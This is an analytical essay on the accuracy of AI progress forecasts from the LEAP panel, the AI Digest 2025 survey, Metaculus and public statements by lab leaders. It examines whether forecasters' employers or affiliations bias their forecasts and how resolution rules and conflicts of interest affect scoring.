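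The forecasts for AI-assisted work seem too low as well, but part of the error came from the survey. The institute had shown panellists a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. Panellists expected the share to double from 2% to 4%. If the newer figures are right, it rose by about two fifths, from 4.1% to 5.7%, so panellists overestimated the growth even though their forecast of the level was too low. In a comparison by affiliation, a group that ignored the starting figure and relied on its own knowledge would have had an advantage on this question.

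Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. The AI Futures Project similarly found that forecasters can be right about one kind of question and wrong about another.

### What the misses can show about affiliation

Todd concludes that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated progress, with the experts coming closest. The institute does not appear to have published accuracy results broken down by lab employment or EA affiliation for any of these questions.

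Judging by the medians, the lab staff and EA affiliates who were most optimistic about progress will probably score best on FrontierMath and coding. But as in the 2022 tournament, nearly everyone's forecasts were too low and the results came from one burst of progress, so the scores can't distinguish insight from a general habit of expecting fast progress.

Todd's record is a rare example of forecasts from an identifiable panellist. He has written about AI timelines for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the EA movement, so he would probably count as EA-affiliated. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% a year earlier. On LiveCodeBench Pro, his forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the panel's average but still far too low. He counts three of his five panel forecasts as within his stated range and the other two as much too low.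 His median forecast for AI companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

Todd is only one panellist, and he chose to publish his results, so he can't represent EA affiliates. He was also defending an earlier article that critics had accused of repeating AI companies' hype. He says he made errors because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. People at any employer could have done the same, and a comparison by affiliation would have to allow for such mistakes before blaming anyone's interests.

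A ranking based on the first surveys may also go out of date quickly. The institute asked panellists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters had been more cautious than experts in the first surveys, but by spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. An analyst should therefore compare the groups separately for each survey.

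### The Millennium Prize Problems

The panel's most striking miss may be its forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Only one had been solved when the panel began. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

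It took about a year. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

A 60% forecast for something that happens is a decent one, with a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for an 80% forecast and 0.49 for a 30% forecast. The speed surprised the panel, but a forecast for 2040 doesn't show how soon a forecaster expected AI to succeed. Someone who thought it would probably succeed in 2027 and someone who expected it to take until 2039 could both have answered 60%.

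Forecasts for earlier dates are more informative. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, which would have a Brier score of 0.86. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate of when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. Scepticism about mathematical progress was therefore common well beyond the panel.

The resolution rule could still affect the scores for 2027. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years. If the rule requires that validation, the 2027 question could resolve "no" even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Forecasters who thought a solution very unlikely would then receive excellent scores only because validation was slow.

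A comparison by employer could well start with this question, because the experts answered it within the same four weeks and disagreed strongly. If lab staff gave much higher probabilities than academics, their forecasts would have been more accurate. But they may have known about unreleased models, so a better score would not by itself show that they were better at interpreting public evidence.

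### Questions to score separately or leave out

The panellists themselves decide the answers to some questions. For example, the institute described three scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that each one best matched what had happened. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal explains that a forecast of how many people will choose a scenario is different from the chance that the scenario happens. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then forecast that 17% of the panel will choose it (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%), even though she thinks its chance is only 10%. The institute changed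 its wording after the criticism but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

Such questions are especially unsuitable for comparing forecasters by affiliation. EA affiliates make up more than a quarter of the respondents, so their opinions in 2030 would help decide whether their own forecasts were right.

Superforecasters can have a stake in the answers too. The panel's fifth survey included a question about when AI would match their forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the institute's summary of the results, arguing that the full report told "a very different story". Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in whether they remain useful. The institute has an interest too, because it runs ForecastBench, the test in question. An analyst who uses superforecasters as a neutral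 comparison group should exclude that survey question.

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to score because the probabilities are so low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts in the ninth survey thought a catastrophe involving AI had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. If none happens by 2030, forecasts of 0.3% and 5% will get nearly the same Brier score.

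The published results so far cover capabilities, adoption, revenue and the wider economy. To distinguish a lab's optimism from a safety group's alarm, the institute would have to score questions about smaller incidents, such as injuries or large financial losses, that could realistically happen within a year or two.

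## The AI Digest survey of 2025

Most of LEAP's questions will take years to resolve, but nearly all the questions in a smaller survey have resolved. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran that survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 respondents forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

The survey's respondents were self-selected. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they advertised the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers also shared their forecasts, which may have attracted their followers.

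According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a considerably larger share than among the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed. If worried people exaggerate what AI will do in the near future, this group's forecasts should overestimate its progress.

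### Forecasts and outcomes

| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
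| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73.0% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, while the survey was open, which changed two starting levels. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI reports that the earlier median on FrontierMath was about 30 points too low and the later one about 10 points too high. These errors offset each other in the combined median, which is partly why it was almost exactly right. A comparison by employer would have to separate the earlier and later answers, and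 even then an OpenAI employee might have known o3's score before the announcement.

The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Part of the error came from the survey, because AI Digest told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72% and halved the error. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found two other likely causes. Some respondents called the test hard without extrapolating from past scores. Others expected labs to avoid reporting high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

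Revenue was the largest miss, and its starting figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the three companies' total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to multiply by about 3.4, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue multiplied by about 4.8. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue (the latest month times twelve) with the total for the year, but of the 33 who explained their forecast, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

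The low revenue forecast does not seem limited to people who worry about AI. AI Digest's background material included OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. The same question ran on Metaculus as *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), and early in 2025 the median of its seven forecasts was $15.7 billion. Seven is a very small sample, though, and some of those forecasters may also have taken the survey.

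On public concern, the median respondent expected the share to more than quadruple, but it rose by about 50%. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. The few who forecast more than 5% tended to expect job losses and safety worries to draw the public's attention.

Across the seven rows, about 77% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, but this is weak evidence of good calibration because there were only seven outcomes. All 111 revenue intervals were scored against the same $30.4 billion, so one surprising year made many people miss together. Only a little over a third of those who answered a question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, so the coverage in that row may be slightly wrong.

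### When the employer decides the outcome

The survey had four more questions about how OpenAI would rate the danger of its own models. Under a framework from 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk before any safeguards as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. AI Digest asked whether the rating in each area would rise by the end of 2025.

| Area of risk | Rise in question | Median probability | AI Digest's resolution |
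|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI controls these outcomes almost completely. It runs the tests, compares the results with thresholds it wrote, and decides what to publish. A model could reach "high" in the second row by giving "meaningfully improved assistance" to somebody with basic training who wanted to create such a threat, and careful people could disagree about what counts as meaningful. A rating can also be a precaution. Coulton (2025) reports in *OpenAI*, a short news item from December, that the company was assuming its new models could pose a high risk.

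An OpenAI employee who took the survey might have seen the test results or helped choose the rating, so a good score on these questions would not show that they were good at forecasting. The company also has a stake in the rating, because its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the release of a model rated "high".

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. The new one had no category for persuasion and tracked biological and chemical risks differently, so in May Binksmith and colleagues announced that both questions would resolve as ambiguous. AI Digest later resolved the biological question as "yes". This is defensible, since Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old threshold by helping non-experts. But the same question also ran on Metaculus, as *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*. In July 2026 it was still unresolved there,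 with a forecast of 10%.

The respondents' score depends largely on the decision to resolve the biological question "yes". With "yes" on all three resolved questions, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The average would have been 0.14 if the biological question had stayed ambiguous, and 0.12 if it had resolved "no".

Dropping a risk category can bias a comparison of forecasters even if the company has innocent reasons for it. If a company stops rating the risks that are rising fastest, the data will lack the questions that worried forecasters would have gotten right and that forecasters who expected no change would have gotten wrong.

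Companies influenced some of the other outcomes too. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI and has the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50. The 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's highest measured score for the model was about 19%. The highest Cybench score came from Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took the survey, notes that Anthropic's model solved 32 of the 39 tasks that the company had reimplemented, out of an original 40. Some respondents had expected labs to keep such results quiet, so Anthropic's decision to publish is evidence, though from only one case, against assuming that labs always hide dangerous skills.

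Revenue also depends on accounting. Epoch AI explains that when customers buy access through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, while Anthropic counts the full price. If either company changed its method, the total could change without any change in sales.

### The direction of each miss

The worried respondents mostly underestimated AI. Their median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, about 13 points too low on OSWorld, and nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, by 7 points. That error may be weak evidence about their judgement, because 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models that Epoch AI tested, though no single model reached that score.

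The misses on Cybench and biological risk are reassurance errors, because respondents underestimated how well AI could hack and how much it could help an amateur seeking a biological weapon. Many had argued, correctly in Epoch AI's view, that a model could hardly invent a new threat, but they overlooked how much it could help a beginner with known ones.

The revenue forecast was also too low, though this is neither an alarm error nor a reassurance error. The labs' own plans may also have been too low, whatever their incentives. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for revenue to grow about 2.2-fold in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less. Fourfold annual growth would multiply revenue by about 2.2 in seven months, but by Todd's figures, the two companies' combined revenue had more than tripled by July. But companies often budget cautiously, so these plans may differ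 from what their staff would have forecast in a survey.

Outside the benchmarks, respondents clearly overestimated only public concern. That question was about Americans' worries, not how dangerous AI is, so the overestimate isn't strictly an alarm error. It is similar to an error in the 2022 tournament, where strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's worry.

The directions of these misses are weak evidence about the group's general habits. All three ratings rose, so any forecast below 100% was too low. If the median probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent, all three would still rise about 12% of the time. Respondents with no particular fear of AI might have missed in the same directions, and the survey had no group of sceptics or superforecasters to compare with.

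The survey also had no question about actual harm. A rating of "high" describes what a model could do without safeguards, and OpenAI can assign it even if nobody has been hurt. The results show that people who fear catastrophe don't necessarily exaggerate next year's capabilities, but they can't show whether the same is true of next year's accidents.

### The split by expected date of human-level AI

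Epoch AI published one comparison between groups of respondents. It split them into those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later, and compared their scores on the five benchmarks. Higher scores are better. The early group had a mean of −0.014 and a median of +0.023, and the late group had a mean of +0.059 and a median of +0.088.

The averages differ by 0.073, on a leaderboard where scores ran from about −6 to 2. The p-value is 0.39, meaning that if the two groups were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. So the data are not good evidence that either group forecast better.

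Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid progress on them and still think that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

A p-value of 0.39 also doesn't show that the groups were equally accurate. It implies a standard error of about 0.085, so a true gap of 0.15, twice the one observed, would usually have gone undetected. More respondents would have reduced that error, but the result would still have covered only five benchmarks in one year. If scores had risen somewhat faster, the group with shorter timelines might have been more accurate.

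The same test could compare lab staff with everyone else if AI Digest knew where people worked, but it apparently doesn't. Binksmith and colleagues list three optional background questions, about timelines, the risk from advanced AI, and years of experience in the field. The answers don't distinguish an engineer at OpenAI from a doctoral student or an employee of a safety charity.

Suppose the survey had recorded employers and 20 respondents had worked at frontier labs. If scores varied as much as the timelines comparison suggests, with roughly 200 people in each timelines group, the lab employees' average score would have to differ from everyone else's by about 0.38 for the difference to be statistically significant. That is five times the gap between the timelines groups.

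The survey's five benchmarks would allow a rough look at capability, but adoption would rest on the single revenue question.

### One employer's staff, and the survey for 2026

Results are available for one employer, the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*. It reports the ranks of its staff who took part and agreed to be named. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. If ranks were random, three people would all finish in the top 41 only about once in a thousand times.

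They did especially well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median respondent expected, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. In their worst misses, Vollmer expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo expected too much on RE-Bench. So the staff of a group that warns about AI overestimated capabilities on these questions, but they still forecast better overall than most respondents.

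The odds of one in a thousand overstate the evidence. Colleagues who discuss AI every day are likely to be right or wrong together. Two researchers from the same organisation, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, also helped to create the survey, so its questions were about things the organisation already followed closely. Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved. He kept his own name off the leaderboard for that reason, but he was still judging questions on which his colleagues were competing.

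AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, closing it on 25 January. Their announcement describes questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. It doesn't mention recording forecasters' employers or funders. Lifland again has the final say on resolutions.

An employer can still decide one of the new outcomes. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* copies a question from the survey. OpenAI grades the test, which covers research and engineering bottlenecks. If OpenAI changes the tasks, the latest official version counts, and if it publishes no results in 2026, the question resolves as ambiguous.

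Other questions depend on data from outside the labs. METR supplies the data for one on how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles, according to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* The polling company YouGov supplies the data for another on whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, according to Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*. If AI Digest asked its respondents where they worked in January 2026, it could compare OpenAI's staff with other respondents on each kind of question. If OpenAI's staff did better only on the test that OpenAI grades, that would suggest inside knowledge. If they also did better on the questions that use METR's and YouGov's data, their advantage would be harder to explain that way.

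## Metaculus's record on AI questions

AI Digest's survey covers one year at a time, while the forecasting platform Metaculus takes forecasts all year round. By 2026 Metaculus had collected more than 3.2 million forecasts on 22,000 questions about all subjects, according to its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. Most of the forecasters use pseudonyms, which makes it harder to compare them by employer, even with this much data.

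### How the platform combines forecasts

Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus, and nobody stakes money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in tournaments and a desire to be right among the forecasters' motives. People can revise a forecast until the question closes. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It hides this figure for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones. The community prediction normally excludes forecasts from AI programs.

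Users pick their own account names and can change them every 180 days. An employer therefore can't easily tell which forecasts its staff made, which removes one reason to slant them. Lab employees might still expect fast progress because their colleagues do. If their forecasts differed from those of other users, sincere belief would be a more likely explanation than an attempt to promote their employer.

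Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded Metaculus, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about risks from AI. Metaculus lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects. This may attract forecasters who worry about AI, and it probably affects which questions they can answer.

### Analyses from 2021 and 2023

Open Philanthropy (2023) summarises a July 2021 analysis that examined 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Of the 64, 41 asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17.5 of these developments would happen, and 11 did, so the mean signed error was about +16 percentage points. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would be about 2.5%. But the questions weren't independent, so the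 evidence of bias is weaker than that. Some scores failed to rise because nobody seemed to have tried to beat them.

Another 16 questions had numeric answers. Eight outcomes were faster or more dangerous than forecast, and eight were slower or safer. Only two fell within the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have. The forecasters were overconfident but did not lean toward either side.

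*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) measured accuracy rather than direction. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the platform's "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 across all subjects. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Forecasts were less accurate further ahead, scoring 0.198 when questions resolved and 0.254 a year earlier, though only 13 questions had been open that long.

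Metaculus replied with a review that added related categories. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction scored 0.207. The "Metaculus Prediction", a second aggregate that gave more weight to people with good records, scored 0.182. On 88 numeric questions, the community prediction's average error score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

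Hard questions may explain the seemingly poor Brier score of 0.207. In Metaculus's simulation, even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on those questions nearly a quarter of the time. The review didn't test whether forecasts leaned towards fast or slow progress, because too few questions had resolved since 2021 to update the earlier result. Metaculus also reviewed its own record. When a reader raised this conflict of interest and asked for the data, the company pointed to its public data interface and offered to send the code.

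The most useful of these analyses for judging whether forecasts were too low or too high covers a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved clearly. For each of these, Open Philanthropy found where the outcome fell within the forecast distribution. An outcome at the 90th percentile means the forecast was probably too low, and an outcome at the 10th means it was probably too high. If a forecaster is unbiased, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

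Over all 69 questions, they were. The separate categories looked quite different:

| What the question asked about | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Forecasts too low |
| Computing power | Forecasts too high |
| Number of research papers in a field of AI | Forecasts too high |
| Economic measures, such as technology companies' market value | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

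The overestimates were large. When a forecast was too high, the outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, outcomes would have landed between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

It's unclear how much the overestimates show about AI. One computing measure was a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences take place. The benchmark result is easier to interpret, and the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar one from an experiment in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Steinhardt and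 the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on Hypermind, another platform, underestimated progress the most.

Open Philanthropy funded and graded the tournament. A funder that worries about fast AI progress might welcome finding that forecasters had underestimated benchmarks. But it also reported the overestimates and published its calculations for others to check.

Its review also covers questions from late 2019 and early 2020 that a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered. Of the 34 that had resolved, 23 were yes-or-no and 11 were numeric. Neither kind showed evidence of bias. On the numeric questions, the group's average log score was 1.766, against 0.701 in the later tournament, on a scale where higher is better. The questions were different, so this doesn't show that the group was more skilled. If Metaculus still knows which participants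 were the safety experts, it could compare their scores with those of the other participants on the same questions.

### What has changed since

Nobody appears to have published a newer score for Metaculus's AI questions alone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the community prediction a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. These cover all subjects, so comparing the score with the 0.207 from 2023 doesn't show whether forecasts on AI questions have improved. The paper calculates signed error only for three AI models, all of which overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points.

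In November 2024, Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction, which had the better of its two 2023 scores on AI questions, so that score has no current equivalent. AI programs now also compete on the platform, and a study of forecasters' employers would have to remove the programs' forecasts first. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's best human forecasters were still ahead of individual programs in May 2026.

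The 2021 finding is also a poor guide to today's forecasters. Most of the questions in these analyses resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, and the panels and surveys covering the years since have mostly underestimated AI capabilities.

### Why the community prediction hides employers

Suppose 91 people who don't work for a lab answer a question, with one forecast at each percentage point from 5% to 95%. The median is 50%. If ten lab employees join and all say 60%, the median rises to 55%. It would also rise to 55% if they all said 99%, because a median depends on how many forecasts lie above it, not on how far above they are. If ten safety researchers then join and all say 1%, the median returns to 50%.

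An aggregate forecast can look unbiased even when two groups of forecasters are strongly biased in opposite directions. It can also be biased for reasons unrelated to employers, such as the whole crowd misreading a trend. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know each forecaster's forecasts and employer.

Researchers can get Metaculus forecasts. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) uses 435,259 of them, made by 12,795 people on 2,018 questions. There are few forecasts per person on AI questions, though. In the platform's 2023 review, 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts on the 64 yes-or-no questions, or about five per user, including revisions.

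The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed public platform run by the research organisation RAND, has the same problem. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, 11 of the top 17 names on an AI leaderboard from 2024 had answered only one question. The platform's permanent archive ranks people by username, and its question pages show only the crowd's forecast.

### Finding out where forecasters work

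The simplest approach is to let forecasters disclose their employer. Metaculus's *Privacy Policy* (2024) already allows public profiles to include a work history. The Social Science Prediction Platform, where people forecast the results of research studies, hides names on its leaderboards unless users choose to show them.

Forecasters with good records have more reason to disclose their employer. If only the more accurate half of lab staff did so, and accuracy followed a bell curve, lab staff would appear about 0.8 standard deviations more accurate than they are on average. Asking forecasters for their employer before any questions resolve would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help if lab staff with alarming forecasts kept quiet because they feared their managers. Some people might also lie. Metaculus's guidelines allow it to ask for identification from a user who claims to be someone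 else, but it might never notice a false job title.

Some groups already identify themselves. Metaculus' *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team* collects forecasts from a student group interested in AI risk. Nine or ten forecasters answered each of three questions from the AI Digest survey. The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Student team | AI Digest median | Outcome |
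|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $18.2 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Best score on Cybench | 81.2% | 62% | 82% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top problem | 1.24% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The students were closer than the survey's respondents on all three, and they missed in the same directions. But they forecast in spring 2025, after the survey had closed, so they had seen more of the year's results. Students in a safety club also have no salary at stake. The example mainly shows that a platform can keep a separate record for a known group.

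An analyst could link accounts to named people instead of waiting for volunteers. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* introduces Lennart Heim, one of the RAND platform's "Pro Forecasters". He worked at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, so an analyst could assign each of his forecasts to the right employer by date. However, platforms choose such people for their accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' interview with a Metaculus Pro, *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, explains that Pros must have scores in the top 2% of all users. Comparing the lab staff and academics among them would therefore show little about ordinary lab staff or academics.

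An analyst could also identify pseudonymous forecasters from their comments and writing style. This would expose people who chose not to give their names, some of whom might have forecast that their own employer would miss its targets or cause harm. European and British data protection law covers many of them, as Metaculus' *EEA and UK Privacy Addendum* acknowledges. The resulting sample would also over-represent people who write a lot, since they are the easiest to identify.

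A private employer field looks like the best option. Users would state their employer when they join and confirm it every few months, and the platform would publish only group results. Metaculus has collected similar details for a tournament with the investment firm Bridgewater. Its *Notice at Collection* lists real names, countries of residence and, for undergraduates, their university and class year. Metaculus could share these with Bridgewater, which wanted to recruit good forecasters, whereas a study of forecasters' employers would need to promise that no employer ever sees the data.

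Even then, people could leave the field blank, and many wouldn't know who funds their employer. The platform could ask only for the employer, and researchers could look up its funders in public grant records. But the AI questions on policy and harm described below drew between 17 and 121 forecasters each on Metaculus. If one in twenty worked at a frontier lab, that would be one to six people per question, few enough for colleagues to guess who they were.

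### Questions about policy and harm

Questions about incidents and policy matter more here than capability questions, but neither platform appears to publish a count of them. RAND's archive has 298 scored questions, but these are across all subjects. Of nine outcomes from the two platforms, six were "no" and three were "yes", which gives some idea of the pattern, although the nine aren't a random sample.

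Both questions about serious harm resolved "no". dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked, in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave this a 0.5% chance. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required less damage, such as a two-hour outage at a hospital or power company. Its 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%.

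Government action produced two of the three "yes" outcomes. In Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), 31 forecasters gave an 89% chance that a US president would revoke or substantially change the 2023 order on AI before November 2028, and one did so in January 2025. *FutureEval Spring Results* includes a question on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and the company was. But before 2026, Congress passed no law that substantively regulates AI. The crowd in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* gave that outcome a 99% chance in its final forecast.

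The other four outcomes concerned promises by AI companies, so a forecaster employed by one of them would be predicting the employer's own decision, as with OpenAI's ratings of its own models. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020) asked about a pledge to share extremely large profits with the public. No company made one by 2025, and the 121 forecasters had put the chance at 1%. *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked which labs would have a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to human-level AI, and help it instead. At the start of 2025, OpenAI had one, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

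Revoking the executive order meant fewer rules, so an analyst would have to reverse those forecasts before combining them with forecasts about new laws. The question also shows how early resolutions can distort a record. It was due to stay open until November 2028, so if the order had survived, the question would still be open and unscored. *Surprisingly-early bias* warns about this problem. In its data, 35 events had happened before their questions were due to resolve, and there were no matching cases of "no". Including such questions makes forecasts look too low. The same will apply to a Metaculus question on whether the US will require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, because it can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. The forecast stood at about 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*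 (2025). An analyst should leave out every question whose scheduled date hasn't passed, whatever its outcome.

### Why rare events make alarm hard to measure

A single question that resolves "no" can't show that a forecaster was alarmist. If a safety group correctly gives each of a series of independent incidents a 5% chance, it takes 59 questions for the probability that none happens to fall below 5%. At 1% each, it takes 299 questions, one more than RAND's platform scored on all subjects.

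One event can also reverse the result. Suppose one group gives each of 20 incidents a 5% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. If none happens, the first group's forecasts are 5 points too high on average and the second's are 1 point too high, so the first group looks more alarmist. If one happens, the first group is exactly right on average and the second is 4 points too low.

Strict resolution rules make "no" even more likely. RAND's cyberattack question could resolve "yes" only if the disruption passed a threshold, a body such as a government or security firm linked the attackers to a state, and someone reported that they had made substantial use of AI. An attack would not have counted if nobody noticed the AI. Forecasters who read the rules closely would have given lower probabilities than those who thought only about how dangerous AI is, and this gap could be mistaken for a difference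 in how alarmed they were.

Questions about more common harms would be much more informative. If a group gives 17 independent incidents an average probability of 40% and only three happen, that is reasonable evidence that its forecasts are too high. Platforms could ask, for example, whether a court will find an AI company liable for an injury this year, or how many incidents of a certain kind a public database will record. The database would have to apply the same reporting standard throughout, because more press attention could otherwise look like more harm and make the most worried forecasters seem right.

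## Public predictions by lab leaders, safety researchers, academics and investors

Public predictions are easier than Metaculus forecasts to trace to an employer, because anyone can look up who made them and where that person works. If employers' interests slant forecasts at all, they should do so here, because investors are listening and no score rewards accuracy. But public predictions are harder to score, because few speakers state a probability and nobody writes a resolution rule. Someone has to turn the speaker's words into a question first, and that person's choices can decide the result.

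### Amodei's forecast about code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code "in three to six months" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. He was answering a question about jobs and said he had "a fair amount of concern", so the forecast was partly a warning, though it also advertised what Anthropic sells.

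Press reports changed Amodei's claim. Fortune (2025) stated in a photo caption that AI would be writing all code within a year, leaving out his "may". Ten months later, Fortune (2026) gave the deadline as six to nine months. Anyone relying on the caption or the later article would score a forecast that Amodei never made.

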